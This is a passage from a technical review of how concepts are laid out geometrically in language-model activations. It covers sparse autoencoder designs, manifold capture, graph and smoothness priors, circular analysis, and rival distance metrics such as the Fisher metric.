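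Hindupur and colleagues also built an SAE, called SpaDE, to handle both problems. It gives each feature a learned point in activation space, measures the squared distance from the activation to each point, and converts the distances into non-negative amounts that sum to 1, most of them zero. Its best features had an F1 score of 1 on both kinds of cluster, on the parts of speech, and on a few of the image classes.

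These tests are good evidence that the choice of encoder affects which concepts an SAE can find. They are weaker evidence for SpaDE, because the concepts tested were clusters that never occur together, which is the case SpaDE was designed for. Hindupur and colleagues point out that SpaDE assumes concepts are separated by Euclidean distance and that it can split one concept into overly specialised features, and they don't claim it is best in general.

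### Activations as sums of manifolds

In ordinary text, many concepts are present at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, model an activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds M₁, M₂, …, where S lists the ones active in the input:

x = Σ_{i∈S} mᵢ, with each mᵢ on Mᵢ

They call this an additive mixture of manifolds and offer it as a working model. If every manifold is a ray, the model reduces to the older assumption that each concept is a direction.

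An SAE that represents concepts as points, as SpaDE does, can't separate such a sum into its parts. Suppose an activation is the sum of a point on a ring of 7 weekdays and a point on a ring of 24 hours. Each learned point has to represent a combination, such as Monday at 9, so the SAE needs 168 points to cover them all. A direction-based SAE needs only 7 features for the days and 24 for the hours, because their contributions add up. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for two manifolds in perpendicular subspaces. If the learned points cover the combined shape to within ε, and every point of the second manifold is at least δ from the origin, then every learned point is at least δ − ε from the first manifold. On Llama-3.1-8B, the SpaDE they trained explained about 62% of the variance, while the direction-based SAEs explained 84% or more.

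### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues say an SAE captures a manifold if a single group of at most k features can rebuild every point on it, where k is the dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold (2 for a circle, 3 for a sphere). The alternative is tiling, in which different features cover different parts of the manifold. Tiling comes in two forms. In shattering, the features hardly overlap, so one might be active for Monday and another for Tuesday. In dilution, many redundant features are active at every point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold.

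They prove that capture is possible if k features span the right flat space and no two features in the SAE have a cosine above 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value, which is 1/3 for a circle. The proof uses an idealised encoder that can subtract features as well as add them, whereas real SAEs can only add them. Adding non-negative amounts of two directions reaches only the wedge between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three directions. For three directions to reach the whole plane, two of them must be at least 120 degrees apart. Their cosine is then −0.5 or below, which breaks the theorem's condition. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how a trained SAE will represent a circle.

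To see what SAEs do in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark of 48 manifolds in 128 dimensions, with six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. They scaled all 48 to the same average size, generated two million points by adding up random positions on four manifolds at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 features and k from 3 to 25. (This k is the number of active features, not the dimension above.) They then measured capture for one manifold at a time:

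1. Take the points where the manifold is active.
2. Choose the feature direction that explains most of the manifold's variance, then the one that explains most of the remainder, and so on up to n features.
3. Delete all other features from the SAE's codes and rebuild the manifold's contribution.
4. Compute the share of its variance that the rebuilt version recovers.

A high share when n equals the manifold's dimension indicates capture. This share was highest with about four active features. With fewer, the SAE used the same features for unrelated manifolds, and with many more, it represented each manifold redundantly. But about four features can't capture the manifolds completely. The flat spaces that contain these shapes have 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four manifolds at once takes about ten active features.

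### SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of The Pile. They used ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and two TopK variants, with 32,768 or 65,536 features and mostly 64 to 256 active at a time. The manifolds came from nine data sets, mostly prompt templates such as "They are {age} years old." Moving activations in a straight line between two averages, such as Wednesday's and Thursday's, changed the model's predictions smoothly. This shows that the directions between the averages affect the output, but it doesn't test the arcs, because a straight line cuts across the curve.

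The capture measurement kept rising as features were added and levelled off only when the number of features was well above each manifold's dimension. Real SAEs can't subtract, so even a perfect one would need at least one more feature than the definition allows, but the measured gap was much larger. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the SAEs dilute the manifolds. On the curve of years, each top feature was active over a limited stretch, and the stretches overlapped. Some features tracked the last digit and became active again every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. For weekdays, different features dominated around different days, and the boundaries between their regions depended on the type of SAE.

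The features also differed between SAEs, with only weakly matching directions, but the codes agreed closely on points from a single manifold. This is encouraging for anyone who wants results that don't depend on the encoder. Some agreement is unavoidable, though, because all these SAEs reconstruct the same activations fairly accurately and so have to preserve where the points lie. The remaining problem is to work out which features belong to which manifold.

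### Five ways to group the features

To group features, Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if feature i is active and −1 if not. The model gives each pattern of activity a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The terms hᵢ account for how often each feature is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how features i and j are related given all the others, and it is zero if the two are conditionally independent. Captured manifolds should have positive couplings, because their features are active together. Shattered manifolds should have negative couplings, because one feature's activity rules out the others, and diluted manifolds should have a mixture.

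With only two features, J is a quarter of the logarithm of p₁₁p₀₀/(p₁₀p₀₁), where p₁₁ is the probability that both are active, p₁₀ that only the first is, and so on. The table applies this formula to two features that are each active on 1% of a million tokens.

| Tokens with both active | Correlation | Ising coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 100, as expected by chance | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.49 | 1.32 |
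| 1 | −0.01 | −1.16 |

Correlation hardly distinguishes the last pair from an unrelated one, because even unrelated features rarely occur together when both are rare. The Ising coupling for the last pair is nearly as strong as for the pair that often occurs together. Features for Monday and Thursday could look like the last pair, so an analyst who wants them in the same group should use the coupling's absolute value as the affinity.

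Bhalla and colleagues compared five affinities on features that they had already matched to manifolds using labels:

| Affinity | What it measures | Recovered the groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | Angle between feature directions | No |
| Pearson correlation | Whether the amounts of two features rise and fall together | No |
| Pointwise mutual information | Co-occurrence relative to chance | Less clearly than the best two |
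| Conditional co-activation | How often one feature is active when the other is | Yes |
| Ising coupling | Direct dependence, given all other features | Yes |

They conclude that membership of a manifold depends on when features are active rather than where they point. However, they compared only three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) with three features each, which gives 36 pairs, 9 of them within a manifold, and they judged the result by how clearly the blocks stood out in a plot. Conditional co-activation would be close to zero for features that exclude one another, so its success suggests that the chosen features overlapped. A comparison on shattered manifolds might have given a different result. Cosine similarity doesn't always fail, since Engels and colleagues used it to find their circles in GPT-2.

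Bhalla and colleagues also used the Ising couplings to find manifolds without labels. They divided the features of one SAE into groups with strong couplings, positive or negative, then kept the groups whose codes had a clear low-dimensional structure. This recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they had not been looking for, which encodes the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call such grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts blur the couplings.

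### Smoothness as a penalty

Instead of repairing the features afterwards, an analyst can train an SAE to prefer features with a chosen structure. A common way is to add a graph penalty to the training loss. Let Z be a table with one row of feature amounts for each data point, and L the Laplacian of a graph on those points. The penalty is a multiple of

tr(ZᵀLZ) = Σ_{i<j} wᵢⱼ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

where zᵢ is row i. This is the Dirichlet energy, summed over all features.

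The penalty is also a prior in the Bayesian sense. Minimising a loss that includes (μ/2)tr(ZᵀLZ) amounts to assuming that the codes come from a Gaussian distribution with density proportional to exp(−(μ/2)tr(ZᵀLZ)). Its precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance, is μL. L has no inverse, because the penalty is zero for constant functions, so the analyst adds a small multiple ε of the identity to the precision matrix. For two points joined by an edge of weight 1, this prior gives their codes a correlation of μ/(μ + ε). With μ = 9 and ε = 1, the analyst has assumed a correlation of 0.9.

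In 2018, researchers at Yale introduced such a penalty, called graph spectral regularisation, for the hidden layers of ordinary networks, placing the graph on the neurons rather than the data. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies a similar penalty to SAEs. The method joins neurons that tend to be active together and penalises feature directions that give joined neurons very different weights. It uses the resulting directions to make a model refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. On Llama-3-8B, adding the graph penalty to an otherwise identical system raised the selective refusal score by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 on HarmBench.

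Because the rest of the system was kept fixed, the large gains clearly come from the penalty, but it is less clear that they come from the graph. Averaging the Laplacian over all possible shuffles of the neurons gives a multiple of I − J/n, where n is the number of neurons and J is the matrix of ones. A penalty with that matrix only pulls all of a direction's weights towards their average, much like ordinary weight decay. A real graph therefore combines general shrinkage with information about which neurons go together, and comparing it with no penalty measures both effects at once. Training with a shuffled graph would separate them. If most of the 20.1-point gain remained, the co-activation graph would account for little of it.

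This prior would miss a behaviour that depends on a difference in activity between neurons that are usually active together, because the behaviour's direction needs opposite weights on neurons joined in the graph. Building the graph from the same model's activity may also be circular, as the next section discusses.

Other penalties encourage features to differ. To avoid redundancy, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) penalises features that are active on the same input and point in similar directions. In the ring of ten features described earlier, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.81 and may well be active together, so a strict version of this penalty would push them apart.

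### Smoothness across images and text

When the data have their own layout, the graph can come from that layout instead of from activations. Vision models divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that an ordinary SAE ignores where the patches are, so shuffling them leaves its loss unchanged. The loss is a sum over patches, and in Bayesian terms a sum of penalties is a product of separate priors, so the SAE treats the patches' codes as independent. Real activations are not independent, since a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image.

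The Spatial-SAE joins patches up to two steps apart on the image grid and splits each code into two parts. The encoder estimates the smooth part, S, from the neighbouring patches alone, and S has the penalty tr(SᵀLS). The rest, R, describes local detail and has the opposite penalty, which is low when neighbouring patches differ.

Mencattini and colleagues compared the same two-part SAE with and without the penalties in 159 configurations, using artificial data with known concepts. A weak penalty improved the F1 score in 91% of configurations and a strong one in 79%. When they varied the sparsity and size of the SAE, the strong penalty also made features respond to more unrelated concepts in 49% of cases. Some benefit was to be expected because the data were smooth by construction, though not drawn from the exact prior.

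On DINOv2, they scored each object class by its best single feature, relative to a classifier trained on the activations. At the same sparsity, the Spatial-SAE scored better with all four encoder types tested, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The table gives the averages for TopK.

| SAE | Active features per patch | Variance explained | Relative F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% |
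| Spatial | 16 | 52.4% | 65.4% |
| Spatial | 256 | 69.1% | 57.3% |

The Spatial-SAE loses its advantage in F1 when it has enough active features to match the ordinary SAE's reconstruction accuracy. Mencattini and colleagues argue that reconstruction is the wrong goal, because features that mix concepts can rebuild activations better than clean ones. They may be right, but the F1 score compares features with outlines of whole objects and regions, which favours features that cover an area without gaps. The accuracy lost is mostly in fine detail, so an analyst interested in edges or thin objects would do better with the ordinary SAE.

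The argument about independence started with language, and Mencattini and colleagues credit it to Lubana and colleagues, who argued in *Priors in Time* that SAEs wrongly treat successive tokens as independent. Temporal SAEs take token order into account, which according to Bhalla and colleagues lets them recover more abstract features that persist over time. A simple smoothness penalty along a text shows how such a prior favours persistent features. If each token is joined to the next, a feature active on a single token has an energy of 2, one unit for switching on and one for switching off. A feature active at the same level for fifty tokens in a row also has an energy of 2, so its energy per active token is a fiftieth as high. This suits features for topics and tone, but features for brief events, such as the word "not", a line break or the name of a weekday, could be lost.

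### Blocks of directions

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds the assumption of multi-dimensional concepts into the SAE itself. Its block-sparse featurizers, developed at Goodfire, divide the directions into blocks of b and switch whole blocks on or off. Within an active block, the amount of each direction can take any value, including a negative one, so a block of two directions can represent an entire circle.

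They derive the design from a prior in which each block is off with probability 1 − π and otherwise takes a position drawn uniformly from a ball. The most probable code then minimises the squared error plus a fixed penalty for each active block. The penalty doesn't depend on the position within a block, so the prior limits how many concepts are present but not where the activation lies on each manifold.

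On artificial sums of manifolds, the best-matching block recovered 93 to 97% of each manifold's variance on average, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. These data satisfy the method's assumptions exactly, so the result mainly shows that training works. For DINOv3, a vision model whose true concepts are unknown, Fel and colleagues compared description lengths, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. Specifying what is active takes fewer bits with blocks. Choosing 10 of 1,000 blocks takes 78 bits, compared with 239 for choosing 30 of 3,000 separate features. But larger blocks require transmitting more values, and the total was smallest for blocks of two to four directions.

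The average number of dimensions that blocks used also levelled off at about three, even when sixteen were available. But the measure, stable rank, divides the total variance by the variance along the strongest direction, so it gives little weight to weak directions. In one of the method's own examples, from the vision model InceptionV1, a single sixteen-dimensional block responded to curves of every orientation, where individual neurons and SAE features had each covered a narrow range. As the orientation turned through a full circle, waves with one, two and three cycles made up 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. Each wave takes two dimensions, so the three occupy six, but the stable rank is only 3.4 if each wave's variance is split evenly between its two dimensions.

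The waves are unsurprising, since a closed curve on which similarity fades slowly and exponentially would have shares of about 61%, 15% and 7%. The finding that one block covers all orientations is more useful.

Block sparsity assumes that each concept fits in a flat space of few dimensions. This is a stronger requirement than being a curve or a surface, because even a one-dimensional curve can bend through many dimensions. The character counts that Gurnee and colleagues studied needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance, so a three-dimensional block would leave out part of the curve or share it with other blocks. If a block is too large, training may fill the spare dimensions with an unrelated concept. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) says only that the design should reduce tiling in theory. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) points out that giving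 a block enough dimensions for a concept does not ensure that training will put the concept there.

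## Learning the geometry from the model without circular reasoning

Instead of choosing a distance, a graph or a level of smoothness, an analyst can try to estimate them from the model. But the analyst may then use the same data to choose the geometry and to support whatever shape that geometry brings out. Neuroscientists ran into this problem when analyzing brain scans and named it circular analysis.

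### Double dipping

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) defines a circular analysis as one whose assumptions distort its results. The usual form is double dipping, in which researchers use the same data set both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. In the paper's main example, people in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select the voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) that differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on half the scans and tested it on the other half.

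The classifier identified both the type of object and the judging task with more than 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. Keeping the test half out of the voxel selection reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance. Accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant, so the circular analysis had made a real effect and a false one look equally strong.

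Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis of this kind. Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't conclude that the main claims of those papers are wrong, since the distortion can be small or affect only a side result. Sorting data into groups carries the same risk. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that the quiet ones became more active. Noise alone can produce this result, because a neuron that was quiet by chance will usually be more active the next time.

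Suppose an analyst builds kNN graphs of a model's weekday vectors with 20 values of k, plots the first two eigenvectors of each graph, keeps the plot with the clearest ring in calendar order, and cites it as evidence that the model stores the week as a circle. Seven days can go around a ring in 360 ways, ignoring direction and starting point, so even if the vectors have nothing to do with the calendar, each plot has a 1 in 360 chance of showing calendar order. With 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one such plot is about 5%. If the analyst also searches 32 layers, the chance rises to 83%. Plots from different settings would resemble one another in practice, so the true figures would be lower, but a reader who sees only the chosen plot can't tell how many the analyst tried.

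*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* extends the idea of circularity beyond noise to analyses that restate something already known as a new finding. For example, if the analyst already knows that neighbouring years have similar activations, it is circular to report an arch in a plot of years as a discovery.

### Graphs learned from the activations

Engineers who work with sensor networks often have measurements at each point but no graph, so they estimate one. Dong, Thanou and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Laplacian Matrix in Smooth Graph Signal Representations*, call this an ill-posed problem, because many graphs could go with the same data. They make it solvable by assuming that the data are smooth on the true graph. Their method looks for a Laplacian L and a smoothed copy Y of the data X that together minimise

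‖X − Y‖² + α tr(YᵀLY) + β‖L‖²

The middle term is the Dirichlet energy, and the last term spreads weight over more edges. A constraint fixes the total edge weight, since otherwise the empty graph would minimize the objective. The algorithm alternates between finding the best graph for the current Y and smoothing the data on the current graph. For weekdays, the points would be the seven averages, and each activation coordinate would be one function on them.

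*Large Scale Graph Learning from Smooth Signals* (2017) describes learning a graph by minimising the same energy that measures smoothness on a given graph. Low energy on the learned graph is therefore no evidence that the model organises a concept smoothly. For example, among seven random vectors with 50 independent Gaussian coordinates each, the seven shortest of the 21 squared pairwise distances are about a fifth smaller than average, so any rule that favours short edges will find a graph on which this noise looks smoother than chance.

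Kalofolias (2016), in *How to learn a graph from smooth signals*, shows how much the analyst still decides. The data enter the energy only through distances between pairs, and the analyst chose the distance beforehand. The rest of the answer comes from whatever term the analyst adds to the energy:

- If the only other requirement is a fixed total weight, all of it goes to the closest pair.
- Adding 2σ² Σ wᵢⱼ(log wᵢⱼ − 1) gives the ordinary Gaussian affinity. Setting the derivative for one edge to zero gives ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + 2σ² log wᵢⱼ = 0, so wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²).
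- Kalofolias prefers a term with the logarithm of each point's degree, which forces every point to have an edge, and a penalty β on large weights. With β = 0, distant points connect only to their closest neighbour, and a larger β gives a denser graph.

Learning a graph this way is therefore more like choosing an affinity formula than it sounds, although the analyst does have to write the assumption down.

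Dong and colleagues tested their method on random graphs with 20 vertices and recovered the edges with average F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.93. But they drew the data from the distribution the method assumes, and chose α and β by how well the result matched the true graph, which researchers studying activations don't have. The smoothness assumption also matters. *Learning Graphs from Smooth and Graph-Stationary Signals with Hidden Variables* (2021) built signals from five consecutive eigenvectors of a known graph, and recovery got noticeably worse as the signals moved from the smoothest eigenvectors to the roughest. A network that separates even numbers from odd ones, like the one trained on nuclear physics, would be a hard case for this approach.

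Co-activation graphs link features by how often they are active together instead of by the distance between them. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studies two models trained on gene activity in single cells. It measures how much more often two SAE features are active together than chance predicts, over about four million positions, and keeps an edge only if shuffled data would produce such a value with probability below 0.001. This test justifies an edge better than a threshold picked by eye, but it doesn't remove every false edge. 4,000 features would form about 8 million pairs, so about 8,000 unrelated pairs could pass if the test applies to each pair separately. The number of feature groups also depends on a resolution setting that the analyst chooses.

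Circular reasoning can also enter after features are grouped. When Bhalla and colleagues searched for manifolds without labels, they kept only groups with low-dimensional codes, so the remaining groups are low-dimensional because of the filter. One of these groups tracks temperature, which is a finding because the filter did not select for temperature. Their artificial benchmark also avoids this problem, because the couplings between features recovered groups that they had built into the data.

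Tong, van Dijk and colleagues (2018) deliberately use a circular procedure in *Interpretable Neuron Structuring with Graph Spectral Regularization*. They train a network, build a graph from the co-activation of its neurons, train further with a penalty that makes activations smooth on that graph, and then rebuild the graph from the smoothed activations. They acknowledge that this "reinforces existing patterns in the data".

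Repeatedly re-estimating a graph from data smoothed on it can strongly exaggerate the initial differences in distance. In the smoothing step of Dong and colleagues with α = 1, two points joined by an edge of weight w move from their original distance d₀ to d₀/(1 + 2w). Suppose the analyst recomputes the weight as exp(−d²) from the new distance d, smooths the original data again, and repeats until nothing changes. A pair that starts 1 apart ends 0.36 apart, while a pair that starts 2 apart ends 1.90 apart. The ratio between the two distances grows from 2 to about 5 without any new data.

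The tidy final graph is therefore poor evidence that the structure was tidy to begin with. Tong and colleagues have better evidence from data with a known number of independent features, where the loop found the right number of connected pieces. In a network trained on developing mouse brain cells, the pieces also matched genes that biologists use to identify cell types. The graph penalty for safety steering described earlier also uses a co-activation graph, so its directions are bound to be smooth on that graph. Its refusal scores are not circular, because they come from the model's answers.

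### Smoothness set by a statistical criterion

Instead of learning a graph, an analyst can fix a family of curves and let the data decide how smooth the curve should be. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, does this for concepts with known values, such as the release dates of songs. (Alexander Modell is also the first author of the earlier study of years along a curve.) The method, called the Manifold Probe, has two stages:

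1. Find a function f of the date z that a weighted sum of the activation x can predict. The probe chooses f, the weights w and an offset b together to minimise

   Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz

   It requires f to have mean zero and variance one. The search then repeats for further functions, each uncorrelated with those before it.
2. For each function, use regression to find the direction u along which activations change with it. The curve is u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

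The last term in the formula penalises bending, and λ_f sets the strength of the penalty. Chazal and colleagues had no obvious score for choosing a bandwidth, but the probe can be scored because it predicts a quantity that the analyst can compute from the labels. Modell chooses λ_f by either of two standard criteria. Generalised cross-validation approximates the error on left-out points by n‖y − ŷ‖²/(n − e)², where y is the target, ŷ the fit and e the effective number of parameters. A more flexible curve has a larger e, so it gets a lower error estimate only if it fits the data enough better to compensate. Restricted maximum likelihood, which the experiments use, treats the bending penalty as a Gaussian prior over curves and picks the λ_f that makes the data most probable, averaged over all the curves the prior allows.

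Neither criterion fully removes the circularity. The algorithm alternates between fitting w to the current f and fitting f to the current prediction from the activations, so the target at each step depends on the previous curve. Holding out data is the stronger safeguard. Modell fitted the probe on half the data and scored it on the other half. The data were activations from Llama 2 7B for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and for 17,381 places in the United States.

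For dates, the most predictable function was almost exactly the date itself. After a rotation that made each function close to zero over most of its range, the top five roughly separated the decades. Held-out activations predicted these five with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean). For places, the best function was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude, so the probe found something that probing for a fixed target would have missed. Many of the rotated functions picked out individual states.

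These scores are evidence about the model, but parts of the curve's shape follow from the method. If the first function is the date, any function with mean zero that is uncorrelated with it must cross zero at least twice, so some kind of arch is unavoidable. The held-out half may also be less independent than it looks, because the prompts include the creator's name, as in "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". If songs by Queen appear in both halves, a probe that has learned when Queen was active will do well on the test without using any information about the individual song.

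Modell also added points on the curve to the model's activations for 1,400 test works and measured the probability that the model gave a release year within two years of the target. Adding them in early and middle layers raised this probability, most strongly at layers 8 and 14, but adding them from layer 20 onwards had no effect. The directions therefore affect the model's answers. Steering along a straight line through the same years would test whether the curve's bends do too.

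The analyst still chooses the scale of z, the basis of curves and the penalty. For months, a basis that joins December to January would guarantee a loop, whereas with an open basis, whether the curve closes would depend on the data. The probe also needs many more examples than dimensions, perhaps tens of thousands for a large model, so seven weekday averages would be too few.

### Distances from next-token probabilities

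Two activations can be close together in Euclidean distance and still lead to very different predictions. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, therefore measures distance by how much the next-token probabilities change, using the Fisher metric from statistics. For a final-layer activation h, the derivation is short:

1. The logit of token t, its score before the model converts scores to probabilities, is wₜ·h + bₜ. Here wₜ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix W.
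2. The gradient of log pₜ with respect to h is wₜ − w̄, where w̄ = Σ pₜwₜ is the average row, weighted by probability.
3. The Fisher metric is the probability-weighted average of this gradient times its own transpose: G(h) = Σ pₜ(wₜ − w̄)(wₜ − w̄)ᵀ.
4. Multiplying out gives G(h) = WᵀΣₚW, where Σₚ = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the covariance matrix of the next-token distribution.

A small step v has squared length vᵀGv, which equals the variance of the resulting changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. A step that raises every logit equally has length zero because it changes no probabilities.

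Suppose a model has three tokens with unembedding vectors (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and no offsets. The last three columns give the Fisher length of a small step along each coordinate, divided by its Euclidean length.

| Activation | Token probabilities | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0 |
| (4, 0, 0) | 0.982, 0.0003, 0.018 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0 |

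The same step along the first coordinate is about six times shorter where the model is confident. The third coordinate doesn't affect the next token, so activations that differ only in that coordinate are at distance zero. If all tokens were equally probable, G would be the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. The causal inner product discussed earlier uses the same matrix, so it can be seen as a Fisher metric that ignores the context.

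The analyst no longer chooses the distance but still chooses the prompts, which can determine the shape. If the correct next word is the day after the one in the prompt, and the model is nearly certain each time, its seven output distributions barely overlap. Every pair is then close to the maximum Fisher distance, π, and the days don't form a ring. If the model predicts a comma whatever the day, all the distances are close to zero. A prompt that led the model to split its probability between neighbouring days would give a ring. An analyst who tried all three prompts and reported only the one with the ring would be double dipping, even though every distance came from the model.

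For earlier layers, the derivative of the logits with respect to the activation must replace W, and this derivative depends on all the later layers. The next section covers the empirical question of whether distances in activations match distances in behaviour.

### Distances from interventions

An analyst can also compare features by removing them and measuring how the model's output changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA), which removes one SAE feature in up to 64 contexts and records the change in all the logits each time. If the feature has one consistent effect, the changes all point in the same direction, which FEGA measures by their average pairwise cosine. It computes the inner products from changes in the model's last internal vector using WᵀW, where W is the unembedding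 matrix. This gives the same result as comparing the full lists of logits.

The study examined three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. A selection method had marked one set of features as useful for changing the model's answer in a task about which country a city is in. The table covers those with enough data to analyse.

| SAE | Features | One consistent direction | Some other structure | Diffuse or no supported shape |
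|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,090 | 6,620 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 435 | 718 |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 533 | 1,211 |

Features that support operations such as copying a word from the prompt were even less consistent. Only 3 of 239 had a single direction, as expected, because copying "apple" and copying "car" have to raise different logits. The copying features still affect the model's performance. Removing nine of them at once from the TopK SAE cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other, similarly active features cut it to 93.6%.

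The selection should have favoured features with a consistent effect on country names, so it probably doesn't explain why so few were found. But the selection marked 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE for this one attribute, and many of them may have little to do with countries. The distance is a more serious concern. Suppose removing a feature for France always lowers the logit of "France" by 2 and also changes each of 256,000 logits by about 0.01 in a way that varies with the context. The small changes add up to a squared length of 25.6, compared with 4 for the consistent part, so the cosine between the effects in two contexts is only 0.14. FEGA could then classify the effect as diffuse even though the noticeable change is the same every time. Weighting tokens by their probability, as the Fisher metric does, might give a different count.

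FEGA also tests a fixed list of shapes in a fixed order, starting with a single direction. Hoang and colleagues describe its thresholds as reporting gates, not universal constants. The finding that effects vary a great deal with context would probably hold under other thresholds, because so few features were classified as consistent. Because of this variation, a distance between features will depend on the contexts in which the analyst removes them.

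### Breaking the circle

Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend using separate data for selection and testing. Cross-validation tests on each portion of the data in turn, so the analyst has to repeat the selection each time without the test portion. Choosing k once on all the data and then cross-validating is still circular, because the test data influenced the choice.

For activations, which data to hold out depends on what could cause a chance match. New prompts protect against noise that differs between prompts, but not against the model having an arbitrary arrangement of the seven days that happens to look like a calendar at one value of k, because the same arrangement will appear with new prompts. It would be better to choose k on the months and then use it once on the weekdays, or to choose it on one model and test it on another trained separately.

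A second kind of measurement helps if its result could have contradicted the first. Li and colleagues found that co-activation and feature directions agree, which is a partial check because the same training produced both. Experiments that change the model's output, such as the line breaks in the study of character counts, are more independent of the first measurement.

Measurements can also look independent when they are not. Kriegeskorte and colleagues consider researchers who select voxels by their total response to conditions A and B, then test the difference between A and B. If B has fewer scans, its averages are noisier, and the selection favours voxels where noise raised B. The difference is biased even though the selection treated A and B alike. An analyst with more prompts for some weekdays than others could make the same mistake by keeping the features that respond most strongly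 to weekdays overall.

Analysts who make a prediction in advance can't adjust the geometry afterwards to fit the result. This makes Modell and colleagues' result for dates of the year, where they fixed the distance at the start, better evidence than their slightly closer fit for years. Predictions from the statistics of text, such as those of Karkada and colleagues, are stronger evidence still because they don't use the activations.

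### Whether any geometry is privileged

All of these precautions apply to a set of geometries that someone specified in advance. Graph learning returns symmetric edges with non-negative weights, so it can't represent that one concept contains another or that two concepts are opposites. The Manifold Probe can only return curves that its basis can represent, and FEGA can only return shapes on its list.

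One response is that priors are unavoidable but testable. An analyst states the geometry, derives a prediction that would not follow from a rival geometry, and checks it on fresh data. But a test only ranks the geometries being compared, and some of them tie. Without a penalty on its weights, a linear probe predicts equally well after any invertible linear map of the activations, so its accuracy doesn't distinguish a circle from a long ellipse. The penalty λ_w‖w‖² breaks the tie, but it reintroduces Euclidean length.

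The opposing view is that the model's outputs provide a geometry nobody had to choose. Its best argument is that the linear maps discussed with the causal inner product can change Euclidean distances but leave all probabilities and Fisher distances unchanged. Mabrok therefore calls the Fisher metric more semantically meaningful than the Euclidean one.

That argument counts against Euclidean distance, but it doesn't single out one replacement. The inner product WᵀW in FEGA also depends only on outputs and is unaffected by such maps. In the three-token example, it gives a small step along the first coordinate a relative length of 1.41 at both activations, while the Fisher length drops from 0.82 to 0.14. Neither captures information the model stores for later. After "The meeting is on Monday", the next token may well be a full stop whatever the day, yet the model may need the day two sentences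 later. The Fisher metric is the natural choice for studying how an activation affects the next token, but for studying what the model represents, it is one more prior that an analyst should test like the others.

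## Testing whether a finding depends on the analyst's choices

An analyst who has found that a model's activations for the weekdays form a circle can start by fitting other shapes to the same activations, which takes little effort. Harder tests require artificial data, many repeated analyses, or changes to the running model.

### Fitting rival shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, let several shapes compete. Their method works for any concept whose values have numbers, such as the day of the year:

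1. Scale the values to labels between 0 and 1, and choose a shape, which means a formula for the ideal distance between two labels. On a circle of radius 1, two labels with a difference of δ are 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)) apart.
2. Find positions, in three dimensions here, that reproduce the ideal distances as closely as possible.
3. Use regression to find the matrix W that brings the activations closest to these positions.
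4. On activations left out of the regression, compare the projected distances with the ideal distances dᵢⱼ by computing the stress:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

A perfect fit has a stress, S, of 0. Tiblias and colleagues report −log S, so higher scores are better. Their prompts give a date or time for each of three people and then ask about them, as in "The first person that took a bus was". The table shows scores for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For the last row, Tiblias and colleagues did a separate run, shuffling the labels among the activations and refitting the winning shape.

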